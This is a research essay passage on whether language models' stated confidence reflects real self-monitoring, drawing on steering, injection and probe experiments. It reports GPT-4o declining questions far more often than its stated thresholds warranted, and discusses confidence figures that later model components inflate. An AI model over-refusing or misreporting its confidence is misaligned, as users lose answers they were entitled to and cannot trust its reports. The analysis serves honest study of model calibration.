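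The causal test used steering on Gemma. Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of questions. It declined 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

These numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is. To build the steering pattern, the researchers compared questions where the best answer was much more probable than declining with questions where the two were closer in probability. The pattern may therefore push Gemma directly towards or away from declining, as well as changing its confidence. The researchers also calculated that about two thirds of the effect came from probability moving between declining and answering. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so that shift is nearly the same as the decision it is supposed to explain.

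The researchers also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it already declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma rarely declined, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instructions and used the one that worked best. Users can't count on a model to act on its confidence if it does so only when the prompt is worded the right way.

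The result most relevant to confidence-weighted grading comes from a separate run, in which the researchers showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence. In all four models, the rating helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen option. Yet the ratings were worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence is therefore connected to behaviour in a way that doesn't depend on its accuracy.

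### Using a state and representing it

Even if a signal about the answer causes both the rating and the decision to decline, the model may not be monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues call a report introspective only if it depends on privileged access and comes from a representation of the model's own state, such as one that amounts to "I produced this answer by guessing".

The second condition is harder to meet. Everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare this to the difference between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a "reflective" one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered"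 whenever some number passed a limit could be perfectly reliable without any self-monitoring in this sense.

In earlier work at Anthropic, Claude models sometimes noticed when researchers had injected a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated this with other models and added a condition in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed to detect the injections, often reported an injection in this condition too. They still couldn't distinguish the two cases when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate choice. The models may have been detecting only that something was unusual, which a test using injections alone could easily miss.

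The same group ran another check on the task of predicting labels taken from a model's activations. In one version, a probe trained on short descriptions of right and wrong behaviour produced these labels. The researchers then shuffled the "right" and "wrong" tags on the descriptions before training the probe. Its output still came from the model's activations but no longer matched any obvious feature of the text. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label, which is further evidence that it had been relying on the text.

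The experiments on Gemma do not clearly meet either condition. The question and answer were both in the prompt, so the model may have produced its rating using only information that an outside reader also has. Kumaran and colleagues call the signal "second-order", meaning that confidence draws on information partly separate from what produced the answer. Singh and colleagues use the term for a state that represents another state. If a model re-read its answer, judged that it fit the question badly and gave a low rating, the process would be second-order in Kumaran's sense but not in Singh's. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

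### Why a weaker notion may be enough

A defender of confidence ratings can accept all this and reply that the ratings don't need the stronger notion. Singh and colleagues say that the researchers they criticise define their aims functionally, by what the model can do, and that they object to reading more than this into the results. A student who feels unsure because an answer came slowly is relying on a cue, and may never form the thought "my memory of this is weak". If the student then gives a confidence of 60%, and is right about 60% of the time when answers come that slowly, the teacher has what the marking scheme requires.

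For language models, the equivalent is a figure that follows an internal signal, where the signal tracks the model's errors and also affects what it does. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked models whether their own computation had been altered. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower when its computation had been altered (AUC 0.65), so the confidence figure carried information that the answer lacked. The alteration may just have disrupted the model, which would not be evidence of introspection in Singh's sense, but the lower confidence would still be useful to someone reading the figure.

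The functional reply works better for accuracy than for honesty. An honest report matches the confidence one has, and a language model may have more than one thing that could count as its confidence. In the study of declined questions, stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict what the model did. If the two disagree, it isn't obvious which one the stated figure should match. The case is clearer when later components of the model inflate a figure that would otherwise have followed a better signal. Even on the functional view, the inflated figure misreports something, and lowering it makes the report more honest without giving the model any new knowledge of its errors.

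The reply also doesn't rule out that the model is predicting how difficult the question is. A confidence figure based on visible features of the question can be accurate and can guide behaviour, as long as those features correlate with errors. To expose an unexpected mistake on an easy question, the figure would have to depend on more than those features.

### What training with a confidence reward might change

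None of these studies traced how a model computes its stated confidence after training with a reward like RLCR's. The work on Gemma, Qwen and Llama used the ordinary published versions of those models. The delegation games and the study of declined questions also included commercial models such as GPT-4o, whose developers haven't published everything they trained them on. *ADVICE* retrained models, but with a different method and for a different purpose.

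The results therefore describe the starting point for reward training. Training might improve the signal that forms after the answer, weaken the later components that inflate the stated confidence, or make the later layers rely on the question and ignore the answer.

Training can evidently teach a model to report information that its activations already contain, even when ordinary models fail to do so. None of the eight models that Ferrara tested could report better than chance whether their activations had been altered, although probes detected the alterations in two of them with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model trained to report such alterations correctly identified all 100 altered cases and all 100 unaltered ones in a test that included kinds of alteration it hadn't seen in training. A confidence reward might similarly teach a model to report internal signals about its errors.

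The swap experiment could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could record a confidence-trained model's activations just after an answer and insert them at the same place in the original model. If the original model's ratings then separated right answers from wrong ones better, training probably improved the signal. If they didn't, but the trained model gave better ratings than the original when both used the original's activations, the change was probably in the later layers. This would work only if both models encoded confidence in similar ways, which researchers could check by swapping activations between answers with similar ratings.

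RLCR's models write an analysis of their doubts after giving an answer and before stating their confidence. Some of the signal may pass through that text, as it seemed to with Magistral's written reasoning, and if so, an outside reader could use it too. The researchers would have to hold the analysis fixed while changing the activations to see how much of the stated confidence depends on anything else.
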